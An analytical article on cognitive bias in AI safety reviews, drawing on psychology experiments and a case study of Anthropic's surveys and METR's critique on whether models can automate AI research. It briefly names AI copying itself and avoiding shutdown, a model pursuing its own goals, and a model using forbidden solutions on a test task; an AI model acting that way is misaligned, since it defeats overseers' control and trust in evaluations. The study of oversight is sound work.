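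Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between them by only about 1 percentage point.

The researchers found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which is some evidence that the disagreement did not come from a failure to listen. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The groups disagreed more about what would happen later, and about how the world works in general. Sceptics tended to expect slower change and to demand strong evidence for a prediction as unusual as human extinction.

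The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe damage to humanity within 1,000 years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this as one of the project's surprises. In a safety review, someone who seems unconcerned about AI may therefore be unconcerned only about the risks this century.

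The collaboration can't show that the lack of movement was biased assimilation, because participants did not rate matched studies with opposite results. Many had also heard the main arguments before, and an argument someone has already taken into account should not change their view again.

Different starting points alone could keep experts in disagreement, even if they interpret every new result identically. Suppose everyone agrees that an alarming result has a likelihood ratio of 4. A concerned forecaster at 20% should rise to 50%, and a sceptic at 0.12% should rise to about 0.5%. Both have responded correctly, yet the gap has grown from about 20 percentage points to nearly 50. The sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the concerned forecaster's original 20%. Few safety tests are close to that strong, so a manager who sees a colleague barely react to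 an alarming result should find out where the colleague started before calling it bias.

By September 2025, the institute could score some of the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both specialists and superforecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

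Forecasters who were this wrong about progress have a reason to reconsider, but the scores do not show who was right about risk. A concerned forecaster could say the danger is arriving sooner than expected, and a sceptic could answer that AI passed these milestones without a catastrophe. The scores also come from the 2022 tournament, not from the 22 people in the collaboration, whose questions run to 2030.

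Central bankers disagree in a similar way but can test their theories sooner. In *Policy by Committee*, Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026) studied more than forty years of forecasts and arguments from the committee that sets American interest rates. Members held different theories of how the economy works, kept them for long periods, and drew different conclusions from the same figures. But the committee as a whole leaned towards members whose theories had fitted recent data better. This is possible because new economic figures arrive every month. An AI company can check forecasts of a model's capabilities nearly as quickly, but it can't wait for a catastrophe to learn whose theory of catastrophic risk was right.

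### What expertise changes

Expertise does not reliably reduce the bias. In the direct comparisons with less expert people, aid professionals were about as biased as online workers, psychologists were more biased than undergraduates, and judges avoided a bias that affected the public. The tasks differed too much for a simple ranking, but of the three expert groups, only the judges had a settled method for reaching an answer that most of their profession would accept.

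AI safety reviewers have few methods of that kind. They can check whether test answers were in the training data, or whether a score passed a threshold set beforehand, and an experienced reviewer might be as even-handed on such questions as the judges were. Deciding what a dozen conflicting results mean for catastrophic risk is harder. The field is only a few years old, its tests go out of date within months, and reviewers seldom learn whether an overall judgement was correct. Experience in other professions suggests that these are poor conditions for developing anything like situation sense.

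Experts do raise better objections. Mahoney's referees found a real error when they disliked the result, and Doebel and Hassani's psychologists could spot weak experiments that undergraduates accepted. This makes an expert's bias harder to correct than a student's. A colleague can talk a student out of a bad criticism, but an expert's criticism may be sound, and the mistake may be in a reassuring study that the expert examined less closely.

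## What happens when a reviewer starts without a strong view?

Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 48 subjects who already held firm views on the death penalty. A reviewer assessing a new AI model may have no firm view of what it can do, so there may be no belief for the evidence to support or contradict. This is the main objection to applying the 1979 result to safety reviews. Edwards and Smith did find some bias in students with moderate views, but those students also leaned to one side before they read anything.

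### How firm are reviewers' views?

Hardly anyone has measured how strongly lab reviewers hold their views. The nearest evidence is a survey of AI experts in general. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Safety researchers' average was 1.29, close to strong disagreement, for the statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

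The experts' beliefs also clustered. Those who thought the risks were overstated tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own and that people could simply switch them off. If reviewers resemble these experts, they bring a general outlook even to a model they have never seen.

But only about a tenth of the people Field contacted for the survey replied, and fewer than a dozen of them were safety researchers, most from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Field did not ask whether any respondents reviewed models for a developer. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI companies, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could be lethal (Fortune, 2026). That public statement suggests strong views, but it comes from only one manager.

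A reviewer can also have a strong view about AI in general without having one about a particular model. A researcher can be sure that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and have no idea whether a newly released model can help a novice grow a virus.

### Four things people call a prior

This uncertainty is partly about words. In arguments about safety reviews, people use "prior" for a starting probability and also for other things that can tilt a conclusion:

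- **A belief about the capability.** A reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can help a novice make a weapon.
- **Trust in a method.** She thinks trials with volunteers are more informative than automated tests, whatever they find.
- **A wish about release.** She hopes the model ships on time, or hopes it doesn't.
- **A default conclusion.** A rule determines what the company must assume when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI followed a default of this kind when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold.

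The 1979 experiment concerns only beliefs of the first kind. The four versions of the materials cancelled out any preference for a method. The students had no decision to make and no rule for what to conclude from evenly balanced evidence. They may have wanted their own side to be right, but the experiment can't separate that wish from the belief because the experimenters selected people whose attitudes and beliefs matched.

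A company's default decision can look like bias even when its reviewers have weighed the evidence fairly. Suppose reviewers at two companies see the same evidence and all put the chance of a dangerous capability at 40%. One company must treat a model as dangerous unless it can rule the danger out, and the other must treat it as safe unless someone proves the danger. The companies will reach opposite decisions. An outsider checking for bias has to look at the reviewers' estimates as well as the decisions.

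### How a first impression takes over

Even a reviewer with none of these leanings will probably acquire one as she reads. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, studied people who were still making up their minds. In one demonstration, participants chose between two restaurants. Experiments of this type usually work as follows:

1. The participant reads one piece of information about the options.
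2. She rates how far it favours one option over the other.
3. She says which option is ahead so far, and often how confident she is.
4. She reads the next piece of information and answers the same questions.
5. The researchers compare her ratings with those of a control group who judged the same information without choosing between the options.

If the participant is leaning towards restaurant A, and rates the next item as more favourable to A than the control group did, she has distorted it. This is predecisional distortion, the tendency to interpret new information in favour of whichever option is currently ahead. Russo and colleagues found it both when they had given people a reason to prefer one option beforehand and when people started with no preference and developed one along the way.

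*Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015), a review of this research, describes an especially clear case. Participants compared two apartments that had some identical features, such as "tasteful, newly renovated interiors", and rated the same feature more favourably when it belonged to the apartment they were leaning towards. The usual explanation is that people want their beliefs to fit together. A good kitchen improves their opinion of an apartment, as it should, but liking the apartment also improves their opinion of the kitchen.

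The first item often determines which option takes the lead, so the order of the items can affect the final choice. According to DeKay, changing the order typically shifts the share of people who choose an option by 20 to 30 percentage points or more, even though everyone eventually sees the same information. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) found that an early lead could bias choices even when the leading product was the inferior one.

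A safety reviewer usually judges one model rather than comparing two options. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 118 students were asked whether they would spend a $150 gift on an electronic organiser. They all read the same six descriptions, four of which were neutral. Some students first read a favourable account of what the device could do, while others first read its price, $199, which was more than the gift would cover.

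| | Favourable description first | Price first |
|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards buying after one description | 44% | 22% |
| Average rating of the four neutral descriptions, from 1 to 9 | 6.06 | 4.86 |
| Would buy after all six | 48% | 22% |

Most of the students' later reading was neutral, and the last strong item went against their first impression, but the initial difference did not shrink. Their choices therefore fail Kelly's order test. Bond and colleagues found a similar pattern when 54 students assessed scholarship applicants. That result is weaker evidence because the researchers did not control the first impression, and a student who marks everyone generously will rate both the first item and the later ones highly.

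Buying an organiser is a matter of taste, whereas a reviewer estimates a probability. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (Russo, 2018) describes an experiment closer to her task. Participants decided whether to invest in a hotel, based only on how likely it was to fail financially. After each new fact, they judged what it implied and revised their estimate. They also interpreted new facts in favour of the decision they were leaning towards, as the organiser buyers had.

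People don't seem to notice this distortion. When researchers described it to participants and asked how much they had just shown, their estimates were essentially uncorrelated with the actual amount. In one experiment, paying people for accuracy made the distortion worse, which Russo attributes to the good mood the payment produced.

*Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* reports that people's final choices did not change significantly when researchers stopped repeatedly asking them who was ahead, which suggests that the questions did not create the effect. *Predecisional distortion of product information* reports distortion even in people who did not have to choose anything, so a reviewer who postpones her verdict could still form a private favourite.

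Distortion also appears to affect how people read evidence more than which evidence they look for. In three experiments, *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* found that people who had not yet chosen sought a balance of positive and negative information, then evaluated it in favour of the option they preferred. A reviewer without strong views might therefore pick a fair set of tests and still misread the results. Taber and Lodge's participants, who argued about politics, did however tend to choose their own side's arguments.

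Two findings seem to favour the neutral reviewer. In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, about 500 people who started without extreme attitudes responded about equally to evidence on each side. The appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* reports that, after adjusting for background and earlier answers, each study supporting deterrence raised their belief in it by 0.25 points and each study against it lowered their belief by 0.24. But the researchers randomised the order of opposing studies and averaged over the orders, so any advantage for the study read first would largely have cancelled out. Kuhn and Lao's neutral subjects formed moderate views after reading mixed evidence, but they could also have been swayed by whichever side they read first.

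Doctors choosing between two diagnoses marked down evidence for the less likely one but inflated evidence for the favourite only slightly. In one study, later evidence influenced the diagnosis more than earlier evidence, and in another the order made no difference. DeKay suggests that the researchers may have drawn attention to the later evidence by asking more questions about it. Doctors also learn to rule out competing diagnoses, which may change how they weigh evidence. A safety reviewer with similar training might be less attached to her first impression, or might give too much weight to the last result she sees.

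### Auditors and salespeople

Auditors are a useful comparison because their profession requires scepticism and they can face legal action over biased work. Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000), in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, expected auditors to distort information less than salespeople, whose success depends partly on conviction.

The participants were 90 auditors from the accounting firm KPMG and 76 salespeople from a drug company. Each person made three decisions, as described in INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes* (2000). The auditors chose which of two client companies to prioritize, and the salespeople chose which of two doctors to visit. Both groups also chose a restaurant for a business dinner and a dry cleaner for themselves.

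Auditors distorted the information significantly less than salespeople, but both groups distorted it substantially. They distorted it almost as much in decisions from their own line of work as in choosing a dry cleaner. The researchers also told some participants they would have to account for their decisions, as they might to a supervisor. This reduced distortion somewhat among the salespeople but not among the auditors, who seemed to behave as if someone was always checking their work.

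However, choosing which client to serve first is a different task from judging whether a client's accounts are sound. Wilks (2002), *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, tested auditors on a central part of their job, assessing whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the senior partner's opinion before examining the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it beforehand rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgements agreed with it more.

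If the auditors had simply been deferring to the partner, the timing should have mattered little, because they all knew the partner's opinion before giving a final judgement. In a second experiment, Wilks found that auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not expect learning the supervisor's view early to make them agree more. On a safety team, an analyst with no opinion of a new model may likewise acquire one when the head of her team remarks that it looks fine, and the test results may then seem to her to confirm it.

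### A week of model testing

Suppose a reviewer has no idea whether a model can help a novice with a dangerous task, so she starts at 50%. She receives five results. An automated test is alarming, with a likelihood ratio of 3. A trial with volunteers is reassuring, with a ratio of 1/3. A staff survey, a red-teaming session and a comparison with the previous model are ambiguous, each with a ratio of 1. The alarming and reassuring results cancel out, so an even-handed reviewer finishes at 50% whatever order the results arrive in.

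Now suppose she slightly favours whichever conclusion is ahead. She multiplies each likelihood ratio by 1.2 when her estimate is above 50% and divides it by 1.2 when her estimate is below 50%. Applied once to an ambiguous result, a factor of 1.2 would move an estimate of 50% only to about 55%.

| Day | Alarming test first | Reassuring trial first |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 75% | 25% |
| Tuesday, ambiguous result | 78% | 22% |
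| Wednesday, ambiguous result | 81% | 19% |
| Thursday, ambiguous result | 84% | 16% |
| Friday, the opposite result | 67% | 33% |

By Friday, the order of the results has made a difference of about 35 percentage points. Much of that difference comes from the ambiguous results, because each one seems to her to confirm the way she already leans. She could defend every step to a colleague, since a reasonable person could read an ambiguous result either way.

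A colleague with the same habit who starts at 10% would finish at about 4% in both cases. No result that week is strong enough to make him think danger is more likely than safety, so he reads all five in favour of safety. His firm belief keeps the order of the evidence from changing his conclusion, but it also lets mixed evidence strengthen his view, which is the error reported in 1979. The example probably exaggerates how much his view would harden, since experimenters who measured attitudes before and after mixed evidence rarely found polarization. The size of the distortion is also invented.

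In real reviews, the order in which results arrive is unlikely to be random. Automated tests can run as soon as a version of the model exists, while a trial needs volunteers and graders. In Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview, the automated virology tasks reached the level the company counted as notable, but the trial with biologists did not. A neutral reviewer who saw those results in that order would begin with a reason to worry. If early tests are more often alarming than later trials, predecisional distortion would make reviewers more cautious, but it would make them less cautious at a company whose quick tests are usually reassuring.

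### New technology, old outlook

People can have an opinion of a technology they know little or nothing about. In late 2006, Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed about 1,850 Americans about nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008). About 80% had heard little or nothing about it. Yet about 90% had an immediate opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, according to a research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009).

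Around 1,500 participants read only a short description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one about possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated the balance from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

The researchers also asked about people's values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect authority and private initiative and tend to play down the risks of technology. "Egalitarian communitarians" care more about equality and collective responsibility and tend to take such risks seriously.

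| Group | Short description only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The two groups barely differed when people had only the short description. They were further apart among people who had read the balanced information, although the overall average was the same. The study, published as *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), compared people who read the information with others who didn't, so the result can't come from participants misjudging how their own views had changed.

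The effect was small, though. Each group's average differed by 0.16 points on a scale three points long, and Kahan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to call a difference in the expected direction significant. Participants did not rate any studies, so the experiment shows polarization but not biased assimilation. Some of the polarization may have been reasonable, because people who have concluded from other disputes that industry hides dangers, or that activists exaggerate them, can sensibly apply that lesson once they learn what the new dispute is about.

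The result also counts against Benoît and Dubra's prediction that groups will not polarize over unfamiliar evidence, unless participants recognised the arguments from older disputes such as the one over nuclear power.

For a safety reviewer, the closest equivalent to these values would be an outlook like the ones Field found among AI experts. She might have no opinion of a new model until she reads the results, and then interpret them according to whether she sees AI as a tool or an agent. But whether risks outweigh benefits is partly a question of values, so the study is a better guide to arguments about releasing a model than to arguments about whether it has crossed a capability threshold.

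The researchers also found that, before participants read anything, 81% of those who already knew about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the knowledgeable group also worried less about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which learning about nanotechnology can't explain. More likely, people who worry less about risks in general had been more inclined to read about nanotechnology. Field found that the experts least concerned about AI knew least about safety concepts, and recommended teaching those concepts. The nanotechnology data give reason to doubt that teaching alone would change these experts' minds, since people who already worry about AI may be more likely to study its dangers.

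### Working for one side

A reviewer's job can also bias her. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from the largest American accounting firms five cases in which the rules did not settle how a company should report its finances. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for a potential outside investor. On average, those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

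The cases were hypothetical and no client was waiting for the answer, so the auditors were under less pressure than they would be in their work. The consent form was also titled "Auditor independence and bias", which may have made the participants wary. But the difference between the groups in the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items was less clear, and could be due to chance.

Moore and colleagues then tested whether people with an assigned role believe their own biased reports. They assigned 112 volunteers to be the buyer, seller, buyer's agent or seller's agent in the sale of an invented company. After advising their clients, the agents estimated the company's value. The clients never saw these estimates, and agents earned a bonus if they came close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set.

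Sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The gap did not depend significantly on whether the agents earned a fixed fee, shared in their client's profit or hoped for more work. Even agents on the fixed fee, who had nothing to gain from favouring their client in private, did so. The agents knew their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. On average, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimate by $0.9 million and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.1 million, which together account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

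The agents had seen their clients' own valuations, which could have served as a starting point for theirs, but the effect of the role remained after the researchers allowed for this. In an experiment with another 112 people, all the agents earned a fixed fee, and the two sides' valuations still differed by about $5 million. Getting to know the client personally made no significant difference.

Moore and colleagues suggest that people who read material as partisans may be unable to undo that reading later. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues reached a similar view in 1995 by studying self-serving bias, the tendency to see facts and fairness in one's own favour. They assigned volunteers to opposite sides of a lawsuit and asked them what a judge would award. The two sides disagreed less when volunteers read the case before learning which side they were on. In a more recent experiment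 that DeKay describes, participants acted as prosecutors or defence lawyers and earned money for correctly predicting the verdict. Their roles still affected their predictions, because they interpreted the evidence differently.

None of these people had a view of the case before they received a role. Staff who assess a model for the company that pays them are in a similar position, as is anyone whose job is to write a safety case. Other roles can push people towards seeing danger. Red-teamers have the job of finding dangerous behaviour, and an outside evaluator may feel answerable to the public. Role-induced bias therefore implies that people with different jobs will read the same results differently, and that each will sincerely believe their own reading.

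### Where the predictions differ

A reviewer with no strong view would avoid the specific error Lord, Ross and Lepper described, but an early impression, a general outlook or the demands of her job could still bias her. Each of these possible causes of bias leads to different predictions about the same review.

| Explanation | What determines the reviewer's lean | If the same results arrive in reverse order |
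|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation, as in 1979 | Her earlier belief about the capability | She leans the same way |
| Predecisional distortion | Whichever conclusion is currently ahead | Her lean may reverse |
| General outlook | Her values and her view of technology | She leans the same way |
| Assigned role | Whom she works for and what her job is | She leans the same way |

Suppose two colleagues at one company review a model, and only one of them is worried about it. Their judgments should diverge if their earlier beliefs matter most, and err in the same direction if their shared role matters most. Moving a reviewer from the company to an outside evaluator should change how she interprets the evidence only if her role was responsible for her interpretation.

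The explanations also differ over what happens when a strong result changes a reviewer's mind halfway through. According to Russo, people who switch to a new favourite start distorting information in its favour, although some trace of the old preference can remain. A reviewer who began the week reassured but changed her mind on Wednesday would then be too hard on Thursday's reassuring result, whereas someone defending a long-held belief would be too easy on it.

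In practice the causes will often combine. Russo reports that people distort evidence more as they become more committed to the option they favour. A reviewer with a firm belief should therefore distort more from the start, while a neutral reviewer should distort little at first and more as the review goes on.

Russo reports that groups do not distort new information while their members favour different options, but distort it more than individuals do once everyone leans the same way. Choosing reviewers without strong opinions, as the 1979 study might suggest, therefore may not make a review fairer. If they see the first result together and agree about it, they could read the remaining results less fairly than a team whose members hold strong opposing views.

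A final estimate of 33% could come from a careful reading, a firm belief or a reassuring early result. To tell these causes apart, an outsider would need to know when each reviewer saw each result, what she estimated after each one, and whose opinion she had already heard.

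## Did Anthropic weigh the evidence on automated AI research evenly?

No AI developer publishes what each reviewer thought before and after every result. Anthropic comes closest on one question, whether its models can take over the work of AI researchers. During 2026 it published test scores, answers from staff and some of its own doubts on this question for successive models, and METR examined its reasoning from outside. Readers can see some of the evidence that Anthropic rechecked and some that it did not, but not what the reviewers already believed.

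Anthropic worries about this ability because models that do AI research could speed up progress so much that the company's ways of assessing risk no longer work. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

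### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic had built automated tests for the threshold, mostly rule-out evaluations. It reported the results in the model's system card, the document it publishes with each new model, and in its February Risk Report.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Make code run faster (best attempt) | 427 times faster | 100 times |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times |
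| Help a weaker model do better at a text-based task | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| Small research projects like those of Anthropic's staff | 0.613 | 0.6 |
| Forecasting, hard version (a lower score is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 |
| Hard software problems, out of 45 | 21.24 | 22.5 |

The model fell short on the last two, and the software problems were meant for a lower threshold. It passed the rest. Anthropic decided that most of its tests could no longer rule out the ability and planned to stop using them. That was defensible, since a researcher's job includes week-long projects with vague goals, and none of these tasks requires that kind of work. The scores still lowered Anthropic's confidence. It called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model", said it was in a "gray zone", and thought it highly probable that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

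The decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Several of those five had given inconsistent answers. Some doubted, for instance, that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. By its account, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives both the original split and a summary in which 0 of 16 believed the model met the threshold. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic referred readers to the card for details but gave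 only the final result, that "none of the participants believed" the threshold was met. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

Five yes answers out of 16 might not have changed the decision. Anthropic had set no cut-off in advance, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all kinds of work. It is unclear whether five would have counted as "many".

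The choice of respondents may also have affected the result. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of the models, while this one included people from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic said that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who seldom use a model may not know what it can do.

### METR's objections

METR began its review in March, when the model was already in public use, and published it in May as *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

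METR objected most to the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people would all have chosen it whether they each put the chance at 45% or at 1%, but only the 1% estimates would support calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. It also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because METR's randomized trials with programmers had shown how hard this is.

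METR considered the selective follow-up a smaller problem. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic held follow-up conversations only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no reason to think these conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of them.

The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level at stake, and its first line said that staff's answers would help rule that level "out or in". The key question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought a heading like this could lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it didn't object to telling them the survey's purpose.

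One of the five people Anthropic contacted did not directly answer the question a second time. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR treated this as a significant fault. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. Anthropic had also asked staff to assume "modest" improvements to the scaffolding but left that word out of the Risk Report, which made the result sound slightly more reassuring than it was. METR dropped both points from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

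METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the fields that mattered, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model doing so. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. Without outside evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

Subjects in the 1979 experiment rated a study more highly when they agreed with its conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but still found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. However, METR graded each flaw partly by whether it changed the conclusion, so the flaws looked less serious because METR had outside evidence for that conclusion. METR said this openly, so a reader who doubts the outside evidence can regrade the flaws.

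### How one-sided checking lowers a count

Checking only the alarming answers can skew a result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose a company surveys 20 people, 5 of whom really think a model has met a threshold, and a fifth of the answers are mistaken because people misread the question or tick the wrong box.

| What people really think | Answer yes | Answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold met (5 people) | 4 | 1 |
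| Threshold not met (15 people) | 3 | 12 |
| *Total* | *7* | *13* |

The company asks the seven people who answered yes again. Three of them correct a mistake, and the count falls to four. If the company had asked everyone again, it would also have found the person who answered no by mistake, and the count would have been five.

The one-sided check helped here, since 4 is closer to the truth than 7. But its remaining error is always an undercount. However many people the company surveys, the check will miss a fifth of those who think the threshold is met, so the larger sample that METR recommended would not fix this problem.

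At Anthropic, one-sided checking alone probably hid no more than one person who thought the threshold was met. If all five people who answered yes had misunderstood the question, and misunderstandings were equally likely in both directions, then staff answered wrongly about a third of the time. If one of the 16 really thought the threshold was met, there was about a one in three chance that this person had mistakenly answered "unlikely" and so was never asked again. If two of them thought so, the chance that both had made this mistake was about one in nine.

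That estimate treats every changed answer as a corrected mistake, but some people changed their answers because they reconsidered. A conversation about the question may move one person from 55% to 45% and another from 45% to 55%. A company that asks only people who start at 55% to reconsider lowers the count, even if nobody misread anything. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the five changed their minds rather than corrected a misreading.

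A matching check would have looked for people who answered "unlikely" but whose other answers suggested the opposite. Staff estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. If the person who estimated 700% called replacement unlikely, it might have been worth talking to them too. Anthropic did not publish that person's answer about replacement.

The company was more even-handed with its automated tests. It used Claude to look for faults in them, and found some that could have made scores too low (grading failures) and others that could have made them too high (Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of the code-speed task). For most tests it reported the best score from 30 attempts, and for its overall assessment it used the highest score that any version of the model achieved. If anything, those choices make a model look more dangerous.

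### Eighteen answers about Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of being able to do so within three months. This time the company published the answers unchanged, but added that the numbers would probably fall after a clarifying dialogue.

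Publishing the first answers was an improvement, and the forecast had a basis, because the last round of follow-up had reduced the yes answers from five to none. But following up only with people who answered yes can't raise the count, so the drop in February was poor evidence of what would happen if Anthropic talked to all 18. A reader who subtracts a few yes answers from the April survey should also allow that a few no answers might have changed.

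The results of the two surveys also cast doubt on this kind of survey. Five of 16 people gave alarming first answers about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 did so about Mythos Preview, a more capable model. With groups this small, chance could hide a real increase. Staff may also expect more of an entry-level researcher once models have taken over the simpler parts of the job, in which case the survey would understate the models' progress.

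Anthropic also looked for automated research by tracking how fast its models improved. One way to measure this is to estimate how much more computing power the previous model would have needed to match the new one. In February, Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, though it had little confidence in this. By April, its gains were above the earlier trend, and Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI.

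A careful company might give this explanation, but so might one that wanted to avoid an awkward conclusion. METR later looked at the same period with much better access, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's view that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. This gives Anthropic's explanation some support, although METR's finding was about a period rather than a particular model. To show that it had been even-handed, Anthropic would also need to have asked in February, when progress looked steady, whether help from AI was making up for a slowdown somewhere else.

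### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Anthropic then changed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, describes the new rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Under the policy that took effect in July, a model crosses the threshold if two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
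2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

The change answered one of METR's criticisms. METR had pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing researchers completely, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. A model like that might have stayed below the old threshold but could cross the new one.

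"Twice as fast" is also a harder standard than it sounds. Cotra divides progress into growth in computing power and growth in the efficiency of AI methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. In her simple model, the rate of discovery then grows with the square root of labour, so making discovery 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She estimates that it would take about 10 times as much today, because easy discoveries run out sooner when progress is fast.

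This makes Anthropic's February survey look less alarming. The median respondent thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. If that was true of everyone, discovery would have been about 40% faster on Cotra's model, and overall progress would have sped up by less. By November, staff were informally reporting that internal models multiplied their output by about 12. METR's doubts about self-reports apply to both numbers.

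In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

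METR was right about the wording. When an estimate is this close to a threshold and this uncertain, the chance of having crossed it is not far below half. "Not yet" accurately reports the central estimate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Anthropic was confident the threshold had not been crossed.

On 5 November METR published its review of that part of the report, which found that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold. On the same day it published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data on unreleased models.

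The public part of the assessment relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, and the result depended on how it made the comparison.

| Estimate | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
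| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

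The evidence was mixed for METR too, and a sceptic could question its choice of 2 rather than 1.4, which rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR wrote that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

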